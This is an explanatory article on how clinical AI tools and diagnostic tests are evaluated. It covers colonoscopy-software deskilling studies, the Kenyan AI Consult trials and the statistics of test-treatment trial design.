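Software can also affect what clinicians do when they aren't using it. The first evidence of this from colonoscopy came from four centers in Poland that introduced polyp detection software in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after (summarized by Zhou, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

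The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the rate fell at several centers and among most endoscopists, and that the fall pointed to a "genuine change in behavior".

That is possible, but the study wasn't randomized. Zhou notes that the earlier and later patients differed, that the researchers didn't report how long endoscopists spent looking for polyps, and that it isn't clear how patients ended up in the later group. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The study also had too few colonoscopies to analyze each endoscopist separately.

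Endoscopists found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and after (0.062 and 0.063), and they found cancer in 0.8% of the earlier patients and 1.2% of the later ones. They therefore seem to have missed mainly smaller growths, although advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest change.

In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique says that the best performers declined the most. This is weak evidence of lost skill because each endoscopist did only about 42 of the earlier colonoscopies on average. Some of those with the highest detection rates were probably lucky, and their rates would have fallen anyway.

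Pedersen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in Norway. Seven inexperienced and six experienced endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before | With software | After removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
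|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Both studies could be right. Budzyń and colleagues studied endoscopists' unassisted work while they were still using the software on other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues studied it after the software was gone. Endoscopists might pay less attention while they are used to having help, then recover when they know they won't get any. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, which is one way attention could drop. They also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones that endoscopists in Poland missed.

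*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the Polish result. One center installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers analyzed 4,712 patients over three years. Detection didn't decline in the rooms without the software, and the endoscopists with the highest detection rates at the start maintained them. But three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve with practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

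The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak, but a temporary loss of attention is plausible. If attention does drop, trials may have overstated the software's benefit, because endoscopists working without the software may have found fewer adenomas than they would have if they had never used it. Zhou considers this hard to support without examining each trial's design.

### Training, better design and more automation

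There is little direct evidence for the common reply to these results, that people can learn to use the tools. In Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, doctors who used ChatGPT more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4 (interval −7 to 16), while the others lost half a point (−8 to 7). The intervals are too wide to show whether practice helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study of software that makes suggestions during a consultation, cites recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also learn about AI. Training that only encourages doctors to trust a model would lead them to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice, so a fair test of training needs to include cases where the model is wrong.

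The evidence for better design is stronger. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial inspired by Goh and colleagues' result. The researchers built a version of GPT-4 that compared the clinician's assessment with its own and summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those who used conventional resources averaged 75%. The model alone scored 90%. The gain was much larger than in Goh and colleagues' trial, but no group used ordinary GPT-4, so the new design may not be the only reason.

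The format of an explanation can also affect physicians' performance, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found by giving them GPT-4's answers to image-based cases with different kinds of explanation. GPT-4 made frequent errors on these cases, so this test was more realistic than one with a nearly perfect adviser.

If people reduce the benefit of a good model, a third option is to automate more of the decisions. GPT-4 outscored the doctors in the diagnosis trial by a wide margin. An April 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues found that AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning, according to OnPage.

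However, Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had already interviewed the patients, examined them and chosen which findings to write down. A model that talks to patients directly would have to do much of that itself, and the models in Bean and colleagues' study lost much of their accuracy at this stage.

Better information from patients wouldn't solve everything either. Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on written cases. In more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency room immediately. Patient confusion can't explain these errors, because the researchers wrote the cases. The advice was more accurate when the cases included vital signs or laboratory results, which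 most people don't have at home.

Software can automate part of a decision. In the MASAI trial, it decided only which mammograms needed a second radiologist, and the researchers could check that arrangement against the cancers that appeared later, which isn't possible with a score on written cases.

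## A language model in Kenyan primary care, followed step by step

AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during patient visits. It is one of the few language-model tools whose effects researchers have followed from the advice given to clinicians through to patients' health. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed the tool for its clinical officers. These clinicians diagnose and treat patients independently after a three-year diploma, often with no senior doctor to consult.

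When an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, the software sends the record to GPT-4o, which returns a color. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up for serious problems, and the officer has to acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied a rollout in which Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. They report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives one group as 20,859 where the paper has 20,589. That difference equals the gap in the total, so someone probably swapped two digits.

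To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

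These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. That implies it cut diagnostic errors from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* suggests that these unusually high error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

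The ratings were also inconsistent, since two physicians who read the same notes agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance. Random disagreement would make a real difference look smaller, so it can't explain the result, but a preference for longer notes could. By the end of the study, the typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, and a physician who sees only the notes can't tell whether the officer didn't ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

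Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.23). About 60% of patients didn't answer, so Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

The physicians judged that officers without the tool made a treatment error in more than half of visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered were no better a week later. Most of these errors therefore made little difference to short-term recovery. Patients' reactions are also a poor guide to good prescribing. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%), so a tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could look worse on this measure.

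### Good advice that officers only partly followed

Officers needed coaching before they acted on the alerts. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among officers with the tool, who saw the alerts, and among officers without it, for whom the software ran silently. Penda then coached officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

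After the rollout ended, Penda joined a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, sponsored by PATH, a global health nonprofit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They added no incentives for officers to follow the tool's advice.

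Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the outputs that had produced a red alert. They rated 91.8% definitely (49.4%) or mostly (42.4%) safe and appropriate. They considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and were neutral about the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel judged the officer's choice clinically justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Officers followed the advice fully in just 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the 716 unjustified cases they followed it only partly or not at all. Officers apparently didn't act on much of the good advice. But the panel reviewed no comparison group, so these figures don't show how many of the problems officers would have corrected without the advice.

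*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an audit of an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when officers requested it. Reviewers examined 1,469 records from 2024 and found that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, but 115 (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, such as an inappropriate drug. Officers adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 67 of those 115 cases, though the reviewers found no patient who came to harm as a result. The tool's advice reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 records, while the risk remained in another 548. Correcting a mistake may take more work than adding a suggested drug, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but officers don't seem to have been good at telling useful advice from harmful.

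OpenAI wrote in 2025 that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor". The trial supports this for the advice officers received, since little of it was bad, but it doesn't show how many problems the model missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's last treatment check was green. A newer model than GPT-4o might catch more of these errors, although the physicians' ratings were inconsistent.

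### Better notes and similar prescribing

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). If 70% of diagnoses were appropriate without the tool, for example, about 80% would be appropriate with it.

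Agweyu and colleagues separately tracked how officers managed several common conditions and found no clear improvement. The odds ratios in the table are adjusted for clinic and officer.

| | With the tool | Without it | Odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients with correct antibiotic treatment, including none | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Patients on malaria drugs who had a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
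| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Of these, started treatment | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Eligible young children referred to a nutritionist | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

Most of these groups are too small to rule out a useful improvement. The result for new diagnoses of high blood pressure is more informative, because the interval allows only a slight increase. Officers with the tool also classified a smaller share of adults as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%), and officers in both groups tested only about 5% or 6% of the people they considered at risk.

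Antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, more than the $0.04 per patient that GPT-4o cost. The researchers added this analysis after the trial. The saving may have come from cheaper antibiotics, since officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about equally often.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with about 1% of them. The panel, which did not know who had used the tool, then decided which cases counted as failures.

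Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues got an odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08; P = 0.13), or about 23% lower odds of failure with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, reports a 23% decrease.

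The disagreement probably arose because the researchers randomized officers, who saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, Pipeline 90 and 585, and Kawangware 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

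An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is common | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic where failure is rare | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the overall failure rate is slightly higher with it because most patients in the tool group come from the clinic where failure is common. If each clinic had divided its patients equally between the groups, the rates would have been 1.9% with the tool and 2.5% without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

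The adjusted result is the better guide because it mostly compares patients at the same clinic. It also limits the influence of any single officer who saw many patients and had an unusual number of failures, which could be another reason the two results differ. Agweyu and colleagues don't report the number of failures at each clinic, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributed. They do report that the estimated effect favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

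### Whether patients benefited

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. They conclude that it was safe, that it didn't reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest. A modest benefit could still be worthwhile. If the estimate of 5 per 1,000 is right, the model fees come to about $8 per failure prevented, not counting the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

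The trial was too small to detect a 23% fall in the odds of failure because the researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The rate without the tool was 2.0%, as planned, although they say that failures were rarer than expected. A trial would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% fall, by the standard formula and with the researchers' allowance for similar results among patients of the same officer.

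Deaths and hospitalizations were much rarer, with 14 with the tool and 17 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, which is too wide to show whether the tool helped or harmed. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare, and they decided not to extend theirs. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That figure fits deaths and hospitalizations better than treatment failures.

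The tool may also have had no effect on patients. Chance could explain the adjusted result, and treatment of the tracked conditions did not improve in a way that would account for fewer failures. The 2025 phone calls also slightly favored the tool, but data were missing for most patients, so the calls add little evidence.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that 14 days may have been too short to see some benefits. That is true for conditions like high blood pressure, which do their damage over years. But patients would benefit later only if officers did something differently now, and officers with the tool didn't diagnose or treat more high blood pressure than those without it. Longer follow-up might matter more for rare cases. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that an alert prompted her to listen to the heart of a 4-month-old who seemed to have a cold. A specialist then confirmed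 a heart defect. A few cases like this could matter a great deal to the families without changing the trial's result.

Alastair Denniston, also a co-author, gives another explanation in the University of Birmingham's account: many conditions in primary care get better with little treatment. Treatment succeeded for 98% of patients without the tool, so even perfect advice could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. This is more convincing than the possibility that care at Penda was already too good for the tool to improve much. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But the physicians in the 2025 study found errors in the treatment of more than half of patients without the tool, so there was apparently plenty to improve.

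The trial's results also fit the idea that the tool improved the notes more than the care. GPT-4o comments on what the officer has written, and officers could copy parts of its suggestions into the record. Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grade the 2025 notes. Its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. They suggest that the larger reduction may be because a language model had also assessed the notes as officers wrote them.

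Abaluck, Pless and colleagues found a similar pattern in an independent study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, which tested language-model advice for health workers at clinics in Nigeria. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of their patients, and academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans made with the model's help. But physicians at the clinics found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The advice also led to more tests for urinary infections and anemia without significantly increasing the number of cases found.

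Some features of the Kenyan trial could have hidden a real effect. Officers in both groups worked at the same clinics and could share what they learned. The trial also began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, at almost the same set of clinics, so some officers in the control group may have used the tool recently. In the 2025 study, the share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, so they may have learned from the alerts.

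A small benefit to patients seems somewhat more likely than none, but it is probably smaller than 23%, because officers changed their treatment decisions so little. Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" when the University of Birmingham announced them. Before the trial came out, the Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu warned in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026) against celebrating the 2025 study too early. He told NPR that approved AI can still cause harm and needs continued oversight.

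Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who wasn't involved in the trial, told NPR that AI may help most by improving access to care, for instance by drafting notes so that health workers can see more patients. The trial couldn't measure this, because it followed only people who had already reached a clinic. AI Consult in its current form doesn't seem to save time. The median consultation in the trial took 11 minutes in both groups. In the 2025 study, officers spent about 16 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13 without it.

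## When a trial misses a real benefit, and what other evidence can show

The Kenyan trial had about a quarter of the patients it needed to detect the modest benefit that its researchers estimated. Trials of tests are especially prone to being too small, because most patients would get the same treatment whichever test they had. Better accuracy can help only the patients whose results differ between the tests, and the trial averages their gains with the unchanged outcomes of everyone else. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks call this the dilution effect.

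### How dilution works

Suppose 20% of the patients at a clinic have a disease. The old test detects 60% of them, and a new test detects 80%, including everyone the old test detects. Both tests wrongly flag the same healthy people. Treatment cuts a sick patient's risk of a serious complication from 30% to 20%.

| Patients | Share of the trial | Risk with the old test | Risk with the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
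| Sick, and both tests detect it | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick, and only the new test detects it | 4% | 30% | 20% |
| Sick, and neither test detects it | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| Not sick | 80% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 10.0% | 9.6% |

The new test changes the treatment of 4% of patients (20% of 20%). Their risk falls by 10 percentage points, but the average risk across the whole trial falls by only 0.4 points.

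Researchers work out how many patients they need with a standard formula:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates, and the factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual threshold. For rates of 10% and 9.6%, n is about 87,000. The treatment in this example prevents a third of complications in the people who need it, but a trial of the test would need more than 170,000 patients in total to detect the benefit.

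Real trials are much smaller than this. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 103 trials published between 2004 and 2007, a different set from El Dib and colleagues' 103. The median trial had 309 patients. In the clinic example, a trial of that size would find a significant benefit about 3% of the time and a significant harm about 2% of the time, so its result would depend almost entirely on chance. The observed reduction would have to be at least about 6 points to be significant, some 15 times the true effect.

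The required trial size grows with the square of the dilution, so if the new test changed treatment for 2% of patients instead of 4%, the trial would need four times as many patients, about 350,000 per group. This could easily happen if doctors already treated half of the extra cases because of symptoms or X-rays. In Theron and colleagues' tuberculosis trial, doctors already treated well over half.

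The example also assumes that nobody drops out and that researchers randomize individual patients. Trials that randomize clinicians or hospitals usually need more people, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. But the example leaves out any benefit from speed or a safer procedure, and a test that helped everyone slightly by being faster could need a much smaller trial.

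### Randomizing only the patients whose results disagree

Researchers can avoid most of the dilution by giving everyone both tests, a design described in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021). If a patient's two results agree, the doctor treats the patient accordingly. If the results are discordant (they disagree), the researchers randomly choose which test the doctor will follow.

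In the clinic example, the tests disagree only for the 4% of patients whose disease the old test misses. Their risk is 30% if the doctor follows the old test and 20% if the doctor follows the new one. The formula gives about 290 patients per group, or 580 in total. To find them, the researchers would have to test about 14,500 people.

| | Randomize everyone | Randomize only discordant results |
|---|---|---|
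| Event rates compared | 10.0% and 9.6% | 30% and 20% |
| Patients per group | About 87,000 | About 290 |
| People tested | More than 170,000, with one test each | About 14,500, with both tests |

Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks divide 1 by the same 4% and say that researchers must make the trial 25 times as large, but that is far too small for a trial that randomizes everyone. With 14,500 patients (25 × 580), such a trial would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the benefit. The factor of 25 is right for the number of people to test in a discordant-results trial. When everyone is randomized, diluting an effect 25-fold multiplies the required sample by 25 squared, or 625, if the event rates stay about the same. The factor here is about 300 because events are rarer in the whole clinic than among the untreated sick, which makes the results less variable.

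A discordant-results trial has to be larger if each test finds some cases that the other misses. Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, give formulas for the smallest possible share of discordant results and for the share when the tests' errors are unrelated. With unrelated errors, the clinic's two tests would disagree for 44% of sick patients, rather than the minimum of 20%. The new test would be right for about three-quarters of these patients, and the old test for the rest. Following the new test would then lower their average risk by about 4.5 percentage points, and the trial would need to test 32,000 people to enroll about 1,400 patients per group.

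*The FOAM study* (2018), by van Rijswijk, van Welie and colleagues, describes a fertility trial that compares an ultrasound scan using foam with the older X-ray examination for checking whether a woman's fallopian tubes are open. Every woman has both tests, and the researchers randomize only those whose results disagree. Elzner and colleagues used published accuracy figures to plan a hypothetical follow-up trial. They assumed that, among women whose results disagree, 58% would have a successful pregnancy if doctors followed the foam scan and 48% if doctors followed the X-ray. The trial would need to test 9,286 women to randomize 390 to each group. Under the same assumptions, a trial that randomized everyone would need about 111,000 women.

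The real study had a planned enrollment of 1,163 women, according to Hot and colleagues, and was designed only to show that the foam scan is not inferior. Elzner and colleagues' formulas give an expected total of about 100 to 240 discordant results. Even with 240, the confidence interval for the difference between following one test and following the other would extend about 13 points either way.

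Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, found that the discordant design needed nearly four times fewer participants than a conventional trial in one published example. They recommend assigning each person to a test before doing either one. Otherwise doctors could see that the results disagree and exclude some patients, which would make the two groups different.

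The design also requires that both tests be practical for every patient and that neither affect the other, which rules out many surgical tests. Hot and colleagues point out that doctors know when a patient's results disagree and might treat that patient differently because of it. Doctors may be unwilling to leave someone untreated after a positive result on either test. Because everyone has both tests, the trial measures only the benefit of better decisions, not any benefit from the new test being faster, safer or more reassuring.

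Software that produces warnings is easier to study because it can run silently for the control group, which lets researchers compare only the patients it flags. Wilson and colleagues did this in their kidney alert trial, which enrolled only people whose blood tests had already triggered the software. This removed one cause of dilution, so the trial's null result is more informative than one from a similar number of patients on ordinary wards. Some dilution remained because clinicians had already noticed the problem in many patients.

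### Other ways to miss a benefit

Many trials end too soon to show the later benefits of treatment. Of the 103 trials that Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues reviewed, 53 had a measure of patients' health as a primary outcome. In 22 of those 53, the measure reflected only a short-term response or the state of the disease. A three-year trial of a colonoscopy tool could miss most of the benefit of removing small adenomas, which may take more than ten years to become cancer. But longer trials are harder to run, because patients move away and staff start using the new test on everyone.

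Contamination is when people in the control group get some of the benefit of the new test. This may have happened in the fetal heart trial if staff learned from the alerts. If the control group gets a third of the benefit, the difference between the groups shrinks by a third, and the trial needs 2.25 times as many patients to detect it. Researchers can limit contamination by randomizing whole hospitals, as in the Chinese trial of stroke treatment advice, but that also requires more patients.

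The comparison group can also receive unusually good care. In the stroke trial, doctors without the software already delivered about 90% of recommended care. Hospitals that volunteer for research may be better than average, and staff may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. A trial could then correctly find no benefit at those hospitals even though patients at a clinic with fewer specialists would benefit.

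Software is also harder to test because developers can change it during the trial. Suppose the first version does nothing, and an update halfway through prevents 10% of events. The average reduction over the whole trial would be 5%, and researchers would need about four times as many patients to detect it as they would to detect a 10% reduction. They can avoid this by keeping one version throughout, but they may then be testing a product that nobody uses any more. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o in 2025, and OpenAI had released newer models before the results came out in 2026.

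A trial can stop early because hospitals have begun using the new test routinely, as happened in two of the 103 trials. The Houston stroke trial had a similar problem when Medicare began paying for the software it was testing.

A trial can be too small because researchers have to guess the prevalence, the accuracy of both tests and the effects of treatment when they plan it, often with little evidence. Elzner and colleagues propose checking the overall success rate partway through, without revealing which group did better, and then recalculating the number of patients needed. In their simulations, this usually kept the chance of detecting a real effect close to 80%. The method works badly when outcomes take a long time, as with pregnancies, because researchers may finish recruiting before they have enough results to check.

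### The quality of test-treatment trials

Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues judged 101 of the 103 trials they reviewed to be at risk of bias by the standard criteria for medical trials. In almost all the trials, patients and their doctors knew which test the patient had.

| | Share of the 103 trials |
|---|---|
| Patients didn't know which test guided their care | 5% |
| Clinicians didn't know | 4% |
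| The people assessing outcomes didn't know | 21% |
| Researchers analyzed everyone in the group they were assigned to, with no gaps in the data | 29% |
| Researchers excluded more than 10% of patients from the analysis | 24% |

The 98% figure is a harsh criticism, because hiding the test from clinicians is often impossible and sometimes undesirable. In one trial of patients with suspected clots in the lungs, researchers sent doctors fake scan reports so they wouldn't know which tests their patients had. Investigators who weren't treating the patients made the real decisions. This kept the comparison fair but removed the treating doctors' judgment, so the result might differ in ordinary practice.

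Other problems were avoidable. One trial compared two plans for women starting fertility treatment, with 77 women in each group. One group was supposed to have a laparoscopy, in which a surgeon examines the pelvis with a camera, before treatment. Women in the other group would have one only if their first treatment failed. The outcome was how many women switched to a different treatment, but the researchers counted only those who had the laparoscopy.

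| | Laparoscopy only after failure | Laparoscopy first |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, among women who had a laparoscopy | 13 of 23 (57%) | 31 of 64 (48%) |
| Switched, among all women assigned to the plan | 13 of 77 (17%) | 31 of 77 (40%) |

The published analysis left out the women in the first group who became pregnant without needing a laparoscopy. Counting everyone reverses the result.

Three trials measured the outcome differently in each group. In a study of suspected wrist fractures, the researchers counted unnecessary days in plaster. They judged which days were unnecessary from an early MRI scan in one group and mainly from a later X-ray in the other, so the two counts weren't comparable.

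Trials with weak blinding tend to exaggerate the benefits of treatment, so poor blinding probably doesn't explain why so few trials of tests found a benefit. Their small size is a better explanation. The median group had 166 patients, compared with 425 in ordinary trials from about the same period, although dilution means that trials of tests should be much larger. The quality of trials of tests may have improved since 2007, but Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues doubted it had improved much, because nobody had published guidance on the special problems of these trials.

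Readers often can't tell why a trial found no benefit. *Research waste in diagnostic trials* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues, 2017) checked whether the reports of the same 103 trials described the test, how doctors turned results into a diagnosis, how they chose a treatment, and the treatment itself. Only 5 reports covered all four steps for both groups. The reports described the treatment for only about a fifth of the new strategies, even though it was the step most likely to affect patients directly. When a report leaves out these details, a null result could mean that the test was no better, that doctors ignored it, or that the treatment didn't work.

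### When accuracy studies are enough

Some new tests don't need a trial of patient outcomes. Bossuyt, an epidemiologist in Amsterdam, summarizes a 2006 argument by Lord, Irwig and Simes that accuracy studies are enough if a new test detects about as many cases as the old one but is safer or more specific. Doctors would treat the same sick people as before, and fewer healthy people would have unnecessary treatment or a risky procedure.

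A more sensitive test finds extra cases, but the trials that showed the treatment works included only patients found with the old test. Those trials' results apply to the extra cases only if the new test finds the same range and type of disease as the old one, or if the treatment works similarly across the whole range.

*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) sets out when a change in patient management can be taken as evidence of better health. The extra patients found to have the disease must be at high enough risk of harm from it to make treatment worthwhile, and treatment must reduce that risk by about the same proportion as in earlier trials. The benefit must also outweigh the harm to any extra people who test positive without having the disease.

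Staub and colleagues give the example of MRI for breast cancer, which finds small tumors that mammograms and ultrasound miss. Women with these findings often have more extensive surgery, but surgeons don't know whether it helps them. To establish that it does, researchers would need to show that these women are more likely to have the cancer return, and that the benefit of more surgery is similar whatever the extent of the disease. If doctors are still unsure, Staub and colleagues recommend randomizing only the patients whose treatment is in doubt.

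The same requirements are useful for judging other tests in earlier trials.

| Test | Are the extra cases similar to the ones already found? | Does treatment help the extra cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Xpert for tuberculosis | Mostly, though with fewer bacteria in the sputum | Yes |
| Polyp detection software | No, most are tiny adenomas | Uncertain |
| AI-supported mammography | Uncertain, since some may never cause symptoms | Uncertain |
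| Kidney injury alerts | Yes, the software uses doctors' own definition | No proven treatment |

Xpert is the only one that roughly meets both requirements, but its benefit in trials was small at best because doctors already treated most of the patients whom smears missed. Lord, Irwig and Simes's conditions establish whether treating the extra cases would help, but not how many of those people would go untreated without the new test. Researchers have to learn that by observing practice.

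More specific tests can also be less straightforward than they seem. Staub and colleagues describe a quick bedside clotting test that helps anesthesiologists decide whether a bleeding patient needs plasma. The test is very accurate, and a false negative should do little harm, because doctors would still give plasma to a patient who was clearly bleeding abnormally. The researchers nevertheless began a trial to check whether doctors would give less plasma.

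### Linking separate pieces of evidence

When no single study follows patients from the test to their later health, researchers can combine studies of each step, an approach called linked evidence. Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt (2009), in *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation*, suggest starting with the trial that would settle the question if money and time were unlimited. Researchers draw a diagram of that trial, mark every point where the tests being compared could lead to different care, and look for existing evidence about each point. They need to run the trial only if some important point has no valid evidence.

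For a more sensitive test, the simplest model multiplies four numbers:

Events prevented per patient tested = prevalence × extra sensitivity × share of extra cases whose treatment changes × reduction in risk from treatment

Xpert shows how much the forecast depends on the number of extra people treated. With a prevalence of 24% and a gain in sensitivity of 33 percentage points, it finds 79 extra cases per 1,000 people. If treatment lowers the risk of dying within six months by 20 points and doctors treat only people who test positive, Xpert would prevent about 16 deaths per 1,000. But Theron and colleagues found only 17 extra people treated per 1,000, which implies about 3 deaths prevented. Di Tanna and colleagues pooled trials with more than 8,000 patients, but their interval ran from roughly 16 fewer deaths to 7 more per 1,000, which is too wide to distinguish the two forecasts. The treatment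 records from Theron and colleagues' trial of 1,502 people are much better evidence about which is right.

Researchers often have little good evidence about this third number. Many ask doctors for a treatment plan before and after a test and count how many plans change. In a large US registry of PET scans for cancer, the scan changed the decision of whether to treat in more than a third of patients. Staub and colleagues warn that doctors may be less careful with the first plan because they know they can revise it. A randomized trial that records what doctors actually do is more reliable. In one trial, researchers randomized emergency departments to test a rule for deciding which patients with head injuries need a CT scan. The departments that used the rule did not order fewer scans, so a model that assumed doctors would follow it would have been wrong.

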